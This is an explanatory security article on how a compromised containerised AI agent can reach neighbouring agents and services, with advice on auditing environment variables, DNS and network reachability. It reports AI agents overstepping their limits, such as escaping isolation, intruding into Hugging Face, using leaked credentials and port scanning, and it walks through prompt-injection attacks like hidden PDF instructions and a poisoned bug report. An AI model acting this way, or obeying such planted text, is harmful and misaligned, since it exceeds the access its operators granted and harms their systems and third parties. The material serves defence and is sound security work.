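# Lateral movement from a containerised AI agent to neighbouring agents and services

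## How one compromised agent can reach others

Lateral movement is the stage of an intrusion when whoever controls one computer system uses it to get into others at the same organisation or on the same network. For decades, security engineers have dealt mostly with human attackers moving through office networks with stolen passwords. Lateral movement is now also a concern with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by running code, reading files and calling other software. Companies often run several agents side by side, each in its own container, and an agent that goes wrong can often send requests to the agent in a neighbouring container.

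### Agents, containers and clusters

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step and selects a tool, the software around it executes the call and records the result, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, refuses or runs out of budget. Common tools include a web browser, a command shell, file and database access, outside services such as mail or cloud accounts, and messages to other agents. An agent's tools matter more for lateral movement than the quality of its model, because most of them connect it to other systems.

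A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, so from inside it looks much like a separate machine. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Container Isolation*, a list of running programs shows only the container's own, the file tree seems unrelated to the host's, and the container has its own network stack, the software that sends and receives data. Docker, which made containers popular, creates this separation with namespaces, a Linux kernel feature that limits what a process can see.

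All containers on a machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system. Red Hat's *What is Docker?* says that virtual machines are much more isolated from their host. It also warns that some parts of Linux have no namespaces, so an attacker who gains control of one of those parts controls the host. Gaining control of the host from inside a container is called a container escape.

A container's network stack gives it an address, so even a container with its own stack can contact others and be contacted by them. Kubernetes, the usual system for running containers across many machines, groups the containers into pods and the machines into a cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking*, each pod gets its own address, containers within a pod communicate as if on one machine, and every pod can communicate with every other unless somebody deliberately segments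 the network. The cluster usually also holds internal services, such as databases, message queues, mirrors of public software packages, and servers that offer tools to agents. Programs locate these services partly through environment variables, which are named text values that a process receives when it starts and normally passes on to any process it starts. Passwords are often supplied this way too.

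### One request from a document reader

Suppose a company runs two agents in one cluster. The first reads and summarises documents from suppliers. The second, a deployment agent, takes requests from the engineers' tools, installs software on the company's live systems, and holds the credentials for doing so.

A supplier's PDF contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that reads it. The document agent follows them. It finds the deployment agent's address in its environment variables, because the operator gave every container the same settings. It then sends the deployment agent a request to install a program from a location named in the PDF. The deployment agent receives a well-formed request from inside the company's network, accepts it, and installs the program using its own credentials.

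Four separate things had to hold for this to work:

1. The document agent knew the deployment agent's address.
2. It could open a connection to that address.
3. The deployment agent's access check let the request through.
4. The deployment agent did what the request asked.

Not knowing a neighbour's address is the weakest barrier to a compromised agent, because code that can open connections can also try addresses until one responds. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports that in June 2026 monitoring at OpenAI detected port scanning by agents under test, meaning that they tried many network entry points in turn.

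Raftari points out that a working network path doesn't show that anyone permitted its use. A service that accepts everything from the internal network in effect treats the ability to connect as authorisation, which was the deployment agent's mistake. Nobody at the company had decided that the document reader should be able to install software. A credential can also pass the receiver's check when its user has no permission to use it. In tests of Google's Gemini in May 2026, the model found valid credentials in public code repositories and used them to enter the protected systems of two real organisations without their permission.

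Getting the receiver to act is difficult only when the receiver exercises some judgement. A database runs whatever an authorised client requests. Another agent might refuse, but that is not a reliable defence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. One agent had paused over whether to run unauthorised code on another company's systems when a fellow agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

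The attack in the example uses an ordinary network request and needs no container escape. The document agent's processes and files stay isolated throughout. A stronger boundary around each agent therefore does little against this route, because a virtual machine with the same network access and environment variables could have sent the same request. An escape would make things worse by exposing the host and its other containers, but it is an additional danger with its own defences.

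The attacker in the example also didn't steal a password. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, distinguishes this kind of spread from two familiar ones, moving along network paths and replaying stolen credentials. In what Schneider calls agent-mediated lateral movement, the attacker never touches a credential but persuades an agent that already holds one. Security engineers call a program tricked into lending its authority a confused deputy. Schneider argues that this differs from ordinary credential abuse for the defender, because the logs show an agent using its own permissions and no failed logins. That seems right for detection, but the persuasion still needs a channel, and in the example the channel was a network connection that the two agents had no reason to share.

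### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent counts as compromised here once its actions no longer serve its operator's intent, whatever the cause. The document reader was compromised through prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of attack to the fact that language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. The attacker needs no account and no direct contact with the agent. A single web page containing malicious instructions can compromise every agent that retrieves it, and the instructions can also be hidden in images or audio.

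According to Schneider, the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed in February 2026 that the title of a public bug report could redirect the AI agent that sorted incoming reports for Cline, a coding assistant. In Khan's demonstration, the agent ran a command that planted code in a shared cache, and at the next release that code stole the token for publishing Cline on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Eight days after the disclosure, somebody used a compromised token to publish a version of Cline that installed an unauthorised package on users' machines. A corrected version followed about eight hours later. The public advisory confirms that the token was compromised but does not establish that the attacker used Khan's method, though Schneider thinks it very likely.

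For the people who installed that release, the compromise arrived as malicious code. Agents that write software install other people's packages all day, and a bad package runs with whatever access the container has. It reads the same environment variables and opens the same connections, and no model gets the chance to refuse. *aiAuthZ* (2026) cites two examples from secondary reports. Backdoored builds of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, drew about 47,000 downloads in the three hours they were available. The package postmark-mcp went through 15 clean releases before its developer added code that sent users' email elsewhere, so a careful review of any of the first 15 would have found nothing. (The download figure is no count of victims, since automated build systems can fetch the same package many times.)

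An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were stuck on very hard hacking exercises. They broke out of their isolation, left each other messages on an internal package mirror and intruded into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI described the episode as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Because the models ran with reduced safeguards and had been assigned hacking tasks, the episode is weak evidence about how an agent assigned to read documents would behave, but it is strong evidence that a defence which only looks for attackers can miss dangerous actions by agents.

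*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and related systems, and 92 of them were safety failures with no adversary. Someone suffered real consequences in 87 of those 92 failures, compared with two of the 199 flaws that became public through responsible disclosure. This is partly because accidents become public after something breaks, while researchers try to report flaws before they cause harm. Kumar and colleagues also examined InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, and found that all 1,054 of its cases began with a planted instruction. An agent could therefore pass the whole test and still damage a database when no one has attacked it.

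### Why defenders assume full compromise

Dehghantanha says operators must assume a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This seems excessive, because models refuse many such instructions. Brodt and colleagues treat getting an instruction into the model's input and getting past its refusal training as separate stages of an attack, and the attacker can fail at either.

The case for the assumption is that each way of compromising an agent gets around a different safeguard. Filters on incoming text make injection less likely but can't rule it out, and they need constant updating as attackers find new phrasings. Malicious code never passes through the model, so the model's good behaviour offers no protection against it. When an agent oversteps by itself, there is no hostile text for a filter to catch. In the worst case, each of these leaves something inside the container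 free to use every file, credential and connection the agent had. Planning for that case gives a defender an upper limit on the damage that stays the same when somebody updates the model or invents a new attack.

An operator who strictly limits an agent's access will withhold some that a well-behaved agent could have used productively. Brodt and colleagues conclude that every mechanism strong enough to prevent an attack stage outright makes the system much less usable. They also found that researchers have worked mainly on the early stages of an attack, trying to keep prompt injections out and stop models from obeying them. For lateral movement, they found only three kinds of countermeasure: detecting text that copies itself, restricting which tools an agent may use at each step, and isolating sensitive data from the model.

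### How often it happens

The rate of lateral movement among deployed agents can't be calculated from public records. Brodt and colleagues come closest to a count, having sorted 36 studies and incidents by the stages of each attack. They found lateral movement in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

Brodt and colleagues read this as growth, and it may be, but the numbers are weak evidence. They call the cases prominent but give no rule for choosing them, and most are researchers' demonstrations. If two more of the 2024 cases had included lateral movement, that year's share would have been higher than the later one. Their definition is also much wider than movement between containers, covering any spread to another agent, user, application or device. The eight later cases therefore include a worm that copies itself through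 code repositories and a calendar invitation that led Google Assistant to operate other applications. They identify none of the cases as a network connection from one agent's container to its neighbour's.

A larger collection would not fix this. Kumar and colleagues warn against using even their 487 records to measure frequency, because the counts depend on who publishes, a malware campaign counts as one record, and controls that work are rarely reported.

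*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have had internet access and found three incidents in which agents reached outside organisations during hacking exercises. The incidents were spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Raftari adds that the review missed a fourth incident, which the company found in September 2026 when it examined sessions it had left out. Because the six runs involved outside organisations, the rate is weak evidence of how often agents reach neighbours in a cluster.

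The intrusion into Hugging Face is the clearest documented case of spread through container infrastructure, although the agents were the intruders and the first containers they compromised were ordinary data-processing workers. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran commands on a worker on July 11. On July 12 they went from one worker pod to administrator-equivalent or host-level access across several clusters, and collected database, messaging, code-repository and cloud credentials from workers in four regions.

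## Listing what a container's environment reveals

The document reader in the example found its neighbour's address among its own environment variables. An operator can start by listing every variable in the agent's container and working out where each one came from. Reading the deployment file isn't enough, because the operator writes only some of the values.

### How values get in

A container starts from an image, which is a package of files and default settings. According to Docker's *Build variables*, a variable that a developer sets in the image persists in every container started from it. Variables meant only for building the image can also remain in its metadata and history, so Docker considers both kinds of variable unsuitable for secrets. Anyone who can download the image can read a password left in it without compromising an agent. Docker's build software checks for this mistake,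 but according to Docker's *SecretsUsedInArgOrEnv*, the check goes by the variable's name, so it would miss a token with a name that doesn't suggest a secret.

The deployment file (in Kubernetes, the pod definition) supplies whatever the operator writes in it. It can also pass in the pod's own name and namespace, according to Kubernetes' *Container Environment*. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of a cluster, such as one team's, and is unrelated to the Linux feature of the same name.) Copying one block of settings into every agent's file is convenient, but it gave the document reader an address it didn't need.

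Operators usually keep passwords in a secret store, which releases them only to approved containers. The deployment file then contains a reference, and the platform fills in the value when the container starts. A Kubernetes proposal describes a variant in which a helper container fetches a licence key or one-time token into a file, and Kubernetes sets the main container's variables from that file without giving the main container the file. A secret store keeps passwords out of deployment files and code repositories, but in both cases the value still ends up in the main container's environment, where the agent's code can read it.

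### The variables Kubernetes adds

Kubernetes also automatically adds variables describing services, which are lasting names and addresses for groups of pods. Each variable's name starts with the service's name, in capitals and with hyphens changed to underscores. For a service called redis-primary, at address 10.0.0.11 and port 6379, a new pod receives REDIS_PRIMARY_SERVICE_HOST with the address and REDIS_PRIMARY_SERVICE_PORT with the port. Five more variables repeat the address, port and protocol in other formats. DevOpsCube, a technical newsletter, calculates that a namespace with 20 such services adds 140 variables to every pod. Even without their values, the variable names in this example reveal that the company runs Redis, a data store often used as a cache, and which copy is the main one.

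The five extra variables are left over from Docker's links, an early way to connect containers. According to Docker's *Legacy container links*, a container linked to a database received the database's address and every variable Docker had set in the database's container, including the password if it was one of them. Docker now recommends its newer networks and warns that it may remove links. Kubernetes copied the address format but not the sharing of other variables. Its source file *envvars.go* (2014) builds each service's variables only from the service's name, address, ports and protocols.

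The list covers services in the pod's namespace and those of the control plane, the software that manages the cluster. It includes only services that existed when the container was created. Kubernetes' *Connecting Applications with Services* demonstrates this with web-server pods started before their service. Their service variables initially include only the cluster's management interface, and the web service's address appears after the operator deletes the pods and Kubernetes recreates them. Two copies of the same agent started on different days can therefore hold different lists, and an inventory can go out of date when the pods restart.

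An operator can turn most of this off by setting enableServiceLinks to false in the pod definition. The Kubernetes proposal *Optional Service Environment Variables* (bradhoekstra and kongslund, 2018) introduced the setting for practical reasons. Some programs failed to start when unexpected variables were present, others could come to depend on a service by accident, and pods started slowly in namespaces with many services. With more than 5,000 services, a pod could fail to start at all. None of these reasons concerned attackers. The variables stayed on by default because existing code and documentation relied on them.

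With the setting off, the pod still receives the address of one service, the Kubernetes API, through which programs view and change what the cluster runs. As bradhoekstra and kongslund explain, this address remains because a lot of code depends on it. The setting does not affect variables that come from the image or the deployment file, and it does not close any network connections.

### What DNS still gives away

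A pod without service variables can still find services by name through DNS, which translates names into addresses. According to Kubernetes' *DNS for Services and Pods*, if a pod is in the namespace test and a service called data is in the namespace prod, the pod gets no result when it looks up data but gets the service's address when it looks up data.prod. Unlike the variables, DNS works across namespaces and includes services created after the pod started. If a service's port has a name, a DNS query can also return the port number.

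Some services appear only in DNS, so an operator who checks only the environment variables will miss them. Operators can create a headless service, which has no address of its own, so that clients connect directly to the pods behind it. Kubernetes adds no variables for a headless service, but a DNS lookup returns the addresses of all its pods. A service can also point to a system outside the cluster, such as a hosted database, in which case the lookup returns that system's hostname.

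The environment variables list services by name, whereas a DNS lookup requires knowing the name first. The difference is small in practice, because people name services after what they do, and an attacker can put a dozen likely names into a malicious document. The pod's DNS settings file also already contains the pod's namespace, which is the second part of the name of every service in that namespace.

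Operators can change a pod's DNS settings so that its programs no longer use the cluster's DNS server by default, but code in the pod can still query that server directly if the network allows the connection.

### Why the agent's code inherits everything

An agent's main program starts with the full set of environment variables, such as a database password, and passes them down a chain of other programs. It opens a shell to run a command that the model wrote, the command starts Python, and Python starts a package installer. Each program gets its own copy of the variables, so the package installer has the database password even though nobody decided it should.

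NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that code in a sandbox, a restricted space for running untrusted programs, often inherits secrets its task doesn't require. This inheritance is a default that programs can override. Docker points out that some background programs, such as the one that handles remote logins, remove environment variables before opening a shell. An agent's main program could do the same before each command.

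That helps against a package that reads only its own environment variables, but code written to search further can often get around it. On Linux, a process can usually read the starting environment of another process that runs under the same user account. To keep a secret from the code an agent runs, the operator has to run the main program and that code under separate accounts or, better, in separate containers.

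### Addresses, credentials and descriptions

A compromised agent that has a service's address can try to connect without first searching for the service, which would take longer and be easier to notice. The service may still reject the connection.

Credentials are especially useful because they get requests accepted. A copied credential keeps working after the operator destroys the container, until it expires or somebody revokes it. If the service is open to the internet, the copy may work from anywhere. OpenAI's agents collected several such credentials from Hugging Face's workers.

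Descriptive metadata, such as a pod's name, region or software version, helps an attacker choose what to try next, although it provides neither a connection nor permission. A namespace called payments-prod suggests a valuable target, and a version number may correspond to a known flaw.

A single variable can contain all of these. A database connection string usually holds the server's address, an account name, a password and the name of the database. It's best to classify such a variable by the most dangerous thing in it.

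A clean-up should start with credentials, because attackers can do the most damage with them. NVIDIA recommends giving a sandbox an empty set of credentials and then adding only those that the current task needs. It lists this as a recommended control, below mandatory ones such as blocking outbound connections to arbitrary sites. That ranking makes sense for a coding assistant on a developer's own computer, where blocking a connection can stop a stolen key from leaving, but less so for agents in a shared cluster. There, a compromised agent can use a stolen key against a neighbouring service without sending anything outside the cluster.

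### Sources outside the variables

Listing only environment variables misses some of the most useful credentials, which are stored in files. Kubernetes normally gives each pod a token file for its service account, the identity the pod uses for requests to the Kubernetes API. wener.me's *Kubernetes Environment* lists two other files beside it, which contain the pod's namespace and a certificate for checking that the API is genuine. The API's address is in the environment variables, so the pod has everything it needs to make a request. The service account's permissions determine what that request can do.

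Most agents that read documents or write code never need the Kubernetes API, and an operator can keep the service account token out of their pods. According to *PodSpecV1.cs*, a source file that describes pod settings, a pod that doesn't specify whether to mount the token uses its service account's setting. If the pod definition doesn't mention the token, the operator has to check the service account or look for the token file in a running pod.

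Configuration files also often contain secrets. NVIDIA mentions cloud credentials in a user's home directory, access tokens in project files and SSH keys for logging in to other machines. Long-running sandboxes also accumulate cached credentials and code from earlier projects, so one that has run for a month may hold much more than a new one.

Cloud instance metadata is easier to overlook because it isn't stored in the container. A machine rented from a cloud provider can usually request information about itself from a specific network address, and the response may include temporary credentials for the machine's cloud identity. A container on that machine can often make the same request unless the operator blocks it. The credentials may allow far more than the agent's task requires, since the operator chose the permissions for the whole machine. Somebody has to try the request from inside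 the container to find out whether it works.

### IBM's tests of two agent products

Commercial products have had these problems too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) from 2025. The IBM Research team tested two unnamed proprietary agent products.

One was an assistant that diagnoses bugs reported on GitHub and proposes fixes. The testers attacked a copy of it in an isolated pre-production environment, and they had its application code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They say the code and diagram sped up their analysis but weren't necessary, since a determined attacker could have worked out similar information from outside.

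Eykholt and colleagues found that a person who could only view a repository's code and open bug reports could hide instructions in a report's text, where they didn't show on the displayed page. If the repository's owner then asked the AI assistant to examine the report, the assistant could follow the hidden instructions. It was supposed to run only approved commands, but some of these could start other programs. The researchers used those commands to run their own code and open a connection from the container to an outside server. The container could also reach cloud storage with copies of the repositories that subscribed to the assistant, so an attack through one repository could expose the contents of others. The researchers don't trace this access to a particular variable or file, and a list of variables might not have revealed it.

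The other product was a platform where customers build and publish their own chatbots. The threat here was an ordinary user designing an agent. Two of the platform's tools ran Python code on its servers. When the testers used the first tool to ask for code that would give them remote control, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The second tool ran whatever code the user supplied, with no model involved.

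Inside the Kubernetes container, the testers found root certificates, internal system metadata, and environment variables that named internal service endpoints (the addresses where services accept requests). Nothing restricted outbound connections, and data persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read what another user's agent had left behind.

Eykholt and colleagues write that the certificates, variables and metadata "could facilitate" lateral movement. They do not report taking over any other agent, or say whether the internal services would have accepted a request from the container, so it is unclear how much an attacker could have gained. The certificates may have been of little use, because a root certificate without its private key only lets a program check the identity of servers. The storage in the first product is stronger evidence of a failed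 boundary, because the container could reach other repositories' code.

The two products show that such exposure can remain after a company's own security review, though two cases are too few to establish how common it is. The exposure arose partly from an assumption that cloud infrastructure that had safely hosted ordinary applications would also be safe for agents. Existing monitoring didn't flag the malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses.

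### An inventory for the document reader

Suppose the company from the earlier example now examines its document reader. The agent reads suppliers' documents from cloud storage, sends their text to an outside company's language model and saves the summaries in a database. An engineer lists the variables from inside the running container, because the deployment file doesn't show those added by the image or by Kubernetes. The engineer records what each value is for but leaves out the secrets, so that they can't be stolen from the inventory.

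The table shows ten of the variables. Kubernetes adds several for each service, and the table includes only one of each set.

| Variable | Set by | What it reveals | Does the agent need it? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOG_LEVEL | Deployment file | How much detail the agent logs | Yes | Keep |
| DOCUMENT_BUCKET | Deployment file | Name of the storage area with suppliers' documents | Yes | Keep |
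| STORAGE_KEY | Secret store | Permission to read and change all the company's cloud storage | Only to read one area | Replace with a short-lived credential for reading that area |
| SUMMARY_DB_URL | Secret store | The database's address, with an administrator's name and password | Only to add summaries | Replace with an account that can only add summaries |
| MODEL_API_KEY | Secret store | Permission to use the language model at the company's expense | The main program does, but the code it runs doesn't | Replace with a separate service that adds the key to requests |
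| DEPLOY_AGENT_URL | Deployment file, from the shared settings | The deployment agent's address | No | Remove |
| DEPLOY_AGENT_SERVICE_HOST | Kubernetes | The same address | No | Remove by turning off enableServiceLinks |
| KUBERNETES_SERVICE_HOST | Kubernetes | Address of the Kubernetes API | No | Keep, since the setting leaves it in place, but remove the service-account token |
| REPO_TOKEN | Image | Permission to read the company's source code | No, it is left over from building the image | Revoke the token and rebuild the image |
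| POD_NAMESPACE | Deployment file | The agent's section of the cluster | No | Remove, though the DNS settings still contain it |

The most urgent entry is probably REPO_TOKEN, which has no purpose in this container. Only revoking the token would make it harmless, because deleting the variable from the deployment would leave the token in the image and in every downloaded copy.

The three replacements take more work because the agent needs something from each of those services. STORAGE_KEY is typical. The agent has a good reason to read suppliers' documents, but somebody gave it a key with access to everything because that key already existed. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent used the variable would have kept it.

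The deployment agent's address appears twice, once from the shared settings and once from Kubernetes. An engineer who deleted it only from the shared settings would probably think it was gone.

Suppose the company makes all these changes and the same supplier's PDF arrives again, this time with the easily guessed name deploy-agent in its hidden instructions. The document reader looks the name up in DNS and sends its request. The deployment agent still accepts anything from the internal network, so it installs the program. Removing both variables only meant that the attacker had to guess a name. If the deployment agent had required a credential that the document reader didn't have, the company could have left the address where it was.

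Removing unneeded addresses is still worth the few minutes it takes. An agent that exceeds its task without an attacker directing it has nobody to give it likely names, and it may never try a system it hasn't seen mentioned. If it does search for other systems, the company's monitoring can detect its DNS lookups for services it has no reason to use.

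## Mapping which agents and services a container can reach

Removing the deployment agent's address from the document reader's variables did not stop the reader from connecting to that agent. To find connections like this one, an operator needs a reachability map, which shows the systems each container can open a connection to, even if those systems would reject its requests. Much of that map depends on the default settings in Docker and Kubernetes.

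### Docker's default networks

Docker connects containers on the same machine through virtual networks called bridge networks. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, a container joins the default bridge unless another network is specified, so containers from unrelated applications can end up there together. They can communicate freely, but normally only by IP address, because the default bridge has no name lookup. Docker calls it a legacy feature and advises against using it in production.

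Docker recommends user-defined networks instead of the default bridge. Only the containers attached to such a network can communicate over it, and they can find each other by name. This separates applications from each other, but the containers within an application still expose all their ports (numbered entry points for connections) to one another. Moving every agent from the default bridge to a single user-defined network therefore doesn't isolate the agents from one another, and it makes them easier to find.

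Docker Compose, a tool that starts a group of containers from one file, puts them on a shared network by default. Docker's *Networking in Compose* gives the example of an application with a web server and a database, stored in a directory called myapp. Compose creates a network called myapp_default, attaches both containers and registers their names, so the web server can reach the database under the name db. If a team lists five agents in one Compose file, they can all contact one another unless the team defines separate networks.

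The port numbers in a Compose file are a poor guide to which services a container can reach, because they cover only published ports, which Docker opens on the host for connections from outside the container network. For example, a database might use port 5432 and publish it as port 8001 on the host. Removing the published port would cut off outside users, but a web server on the same network could still connect on 5432. By default, Docker opens a published port on all of the host's addresses, so other machines may be able to reach it.

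A container can belong to several networks. In another of Docker's examples, a proxy can't reach a database because they share no network, but an application container is on both networks and can contact either one. An attacker in the proxy would have to compromise the application to reach the database. Separate Compose projects can also share a network, so a map drawn from one project's file may leave out another project's agents.

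Host networking removes most of this separation. As Docker's *Host network driver* explains, a container in this mode shares the host's network and has no address of its own. It can observe all the host's network traffic and reach every port on the host, including those used by programs that accept connections only from localhost, the address a machine uses to contact itself. Developers often leave such programs without a password because they assume nothing outside the machine can connect.

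### Kubernetes' default network

By default, any pod in a Kubernetes cluster can connect to any other. This changes for a pod only when a network policy, a list of allowed connections, applies to it. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, incoming and outgoing traffic have separate rules, so a policy that restricts what the document reader accepts does not restrict what it sends. When policies cover both pods, the sender's outgoing rules and the receiver's incoming rules must both allow the connection.

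Placing two agents in different Kubernetes namespaces doesn't block traffic between them. One agent only has to look up a longer name to find the other.

The cluster's network plugin, the software that runs the pod network, has to enforce network policies, and some plugins don't. Kubernetes still accepts a policy in that case, but it has no effect. Most plugins also can't distinguish the traffic of pods that use the host's network from the host's own. The host can always connect to the pods running on it, so a compromised pod with host networking can usually reach the other pods on that machine, even if their policies forbid it.

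Kubernetes network policies do not apply between containers in the same pod. The containers share the same localhost, so a helper container can contact the agent beside it even on ports closed to the rest of the cluster. A map can therefore treat each pod as a single source.

### From a name to a connection

Suppose the document reader runs in a namespace called agents and looks up deploy-agent. The name doesn't include a namespace, so the pod's settings expand the query to deploy-agent.agents.svc.cluster.local. Kubernetes' DNS server returns the service's address. When the document reader connects to it, a service proxy redirects the connection to one of the pods behind the service.

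Docker's DNS server is simpler and returns the container's own address, which can change when the container restarts. A map should therefore identify systems by name. In Kubernetes, the map should also record which pods are behind each service, because network policies apply to pods and can't refer to a service by name.

DNS can return the address of a service that a policy blocks, so a successful lookup doesn't prove that the connection will work. A failed lookup doesn't rule out a connection either, since a container on Docker's default bridge can't look up its neighbours' names but can still connect to them by IP address.

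### What to put on the map

The systems that an agent is supposed to use are the easy part. A useful map also includes everything else that the agent's container might be able to contact:

- **Other agents**, including those that other teams run in the same cluster.
- **Tool servers**, which let agents search a calendar, send mail or query a company's records.
- **Orchestrator interfaces.** The orchestrator is the component that runs an agent's main loop and sends work to containers, called workers. Whoever can use its interface can give the agent instructions.
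- **Model servers**, which run a language model or forward requests to an outside provider.
- **Databases and other shared services**, such as caches, message queues and package mirrors.
- **The Kubernetes API** and **the cloud metadata address**.
- **The host**, including its published ports and Docker's own control interface.

Dehghantanha links two of these connections to specific ways an attack can spread. Cloud credentials with overly broad permissions lead to lateral movement, and open, weakly authenticated message channels between agents let one compromised agent compromise others in turn. The operator may have intended both network connections, so the map also has to record what each destination accepts.

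### Tool servers and their access checks

Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI programs to tools. Its specification (2025) makes authorisation optional, so an operator can't assume that an MCP server checks who is calling.

A protected server must check the access token in every request, including whether the token was meant for that server. It answers an invalid or expired token with error 401. If the token is valid but doesn't cover the requested action, the server should answer with error 403. On a map, either error means that the container reached the server but the server rejected its request. A compromised agent can also learn from some 401 responses where the server that issues tokens is and which permissions a caller needs.

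Some MCP servers don't appear on a network map because they run as a process beside the agent and exchange text with it directly. They take their credentials from the environment. Others are for local use but accept network connections. Auth0, which sells login software, repeats the protocol's advice that these should accept connections only from localhost. A developer who makes such a server listen on all addresses, perhaps to get it working inside a container, also opens it to the container's neighbours.

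### How agents advertise themselves

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, is a standard way for one agent to delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that each agent publishes an agent card, a file with its name, its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and the kind of authentication it requires. The card is at a fixed path, so anyone who can reach the agent's web address can request it. According to the A2A documentation, agents can also find each other through a registry or direct configuration, such as environment variables.

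A compromised document reader would learn from the deployment agent's card that its neighbour installs software and how to phrase a request. However, Red Hat (2025) explains that a card must not contain the credentials for connecting, which callers obtain separately, and that the receiving agent must check authentication on every request.

Ghumare recommends leaving the card public and protecting only the address that takes requests, because new callers can't discover an agent whose card requires a login. A2A's documentation warns that a card can reveal internal addresses or sensitive skills, and suggests limiting who can fetch it. Limiting access seems better for agents inside a company, where the operator usually knows all the legitimate callers, but it adds little protection if the agent accepts work from anyone who guesses its address.

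One agent may need several entries on the map. A sample card in Ghumare's guide lists six interfaces on three ports, because the agent supports three ways of sending requests and two versions of the protocol. An operator who adds authentication to one interface could easily miss another. The file name for agent cards changed from agent.json to agent-card.json in July 2025, so a search for cards should try both names.

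If an agent's interface has no authentication, anyone who can connect to it can give the agent tasks, which it carries out with its own credentials. The JavaScript sample in Ghumare's guide has authentication turned off, which is reasonable for a tutorial, but developers often copy tutorial code into real systems.

An open interface can also let a caller reach internal systems that the caller can't contact directly. A2A lets callers register a web address to which the agent sends progress updates, so a caller could register a private network address and have the agent send requests there. Agents should therefore refuse private network addresses.

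### Twelve agents built for security testing

Orchestrator interfaces are easy to leave off a map because operators tend to think of the orchestrator and its workers as one program. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences of weak separation between the orchestrator and its workers by examining 12 popular open-source agents that carry out penetration tests autonomously. In their scenario, the attacker controls the system being tested and tries to take over the agent operator's machine.

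The researchers turned on every optional sandbox and filter but otherwise kept the tools' default settings. They also assumed that operators erased the workers after each job and changed any default passwords. These choices favoured the tools, which would probably do worse if run carelessly.

The attacker first had to get code running on a worker. To measure how often this succeeded, the researchers recreated ten of the tools in a common test system and ran each with six language models against three decoy targets. The agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program in 176 of 180 runs. In the other four, the model refused to start the penetration test. These results are good reason to plan for an attacker sometimes controlling the worker.

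From there, Pasquini and colleagues compromised the host in 10 of the 12 tools. Three of them, METATRON, nebula and xalgorix, had no operating-system sandbox, so the attacker's code ran directly on the host. The other seven used containers that the attacker had to get past. One of these seven gave the attacker access to the host's network rather than the ability to run code on the host. The researchers found no reliable route to the host in the remaining two tools, Artemis and STRIX.

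Some of the containerised tools ran the worker and the orchestrator in the same container, so no container boundary separated them. Others separated the two but left a connection open. RedAmon's worker shared a Docker network with an orchestrator interface that required no authentication. Both containers also had the same internal key, which let the worker read every user's past sessions. AIRecon's worker used host networking, so it could reach an unauthenticated interface on the host, and the agent could use that interface to run code on the host.

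PentestGPT's weak point was a shared directory, where the worker could change a settings file that the orchestrator loaded the next time it started. A map of network connections wouldn't show this, so it's worth adding every directory that one container can write to and another reads.

Ten out of 12 is a result for penetration-testing tools, not an estimate for agents in general. These tools often build their own network packets, which containers don't allow by default, so their developers grant extra privileges. Workers in all the tested tools ran as administrator inside their containers, and several tools also had host networking or access to Docker's control interface. An agent that summarises documents needs none of these privileges and isn't asked to download and run programs from hostile machines. All four researchers also work for Cracken, which has its own AI security-testing platform,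 so they had a commercial reason to look for faults in free alternatives.

The faults in RedAmon are more widely relevant because its worker could reach the orchestrator's interface without special privileges. An open interface and a shared key on an ordinary Docker network were enough, and a company could easily make the same mistake with a document reader.

### Comparing the plan with the network

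The operator should start by drawing the connections each agent needs. Looking at the configuration first can lead the operator to assume that every existing connection is intended. The document reader in the earlier example needs to reach the storage area with suppliers' documents, the service that adds the key to its language-model requests, and the summary database. It also needs DNS to find them.

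Next, the operator works out which connections the configuration allows. On Docker, this depends mainly on which networks each container belongs to, which ports it publishes and whether it uses host networking. Docker's list of the containers attached to a network is more reliable than the Compose file, because somebody may have attached a container while it was running.

In Kubernetes, a pod may make any connection that at least one of its policies allows, so one permissive policy can override several strict ones. The operator therefore has to combine all the policies that apply to a pod to find out what it can reach. Kubernetes' policy system has no built-in way to check whether one pod can reach another, so the operator has to work this out by hand or use a separate tool.

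Traffic logs show which connections the agents actually make. Kubernetes' policy system doesn't record connections, so the logs have to come from the network plugin or the cloud provider. A connection missing from the logs may still be possible, because a well-behaved agent has no reason to try most of the systems around it.

Only a test can settle those cases. With the system owners' permission, an engineer sends a harmless request from inside the agent's container to each destination on the map, first without credentials and then with those the container holds. It helps to start with a connection that should work, because a broken test looks much like a blocked network. A login error means the connection succeeded. No response often means something blocked the request, but the service may be down, so the engineer should repeat the request from a container that is supposed to have access.

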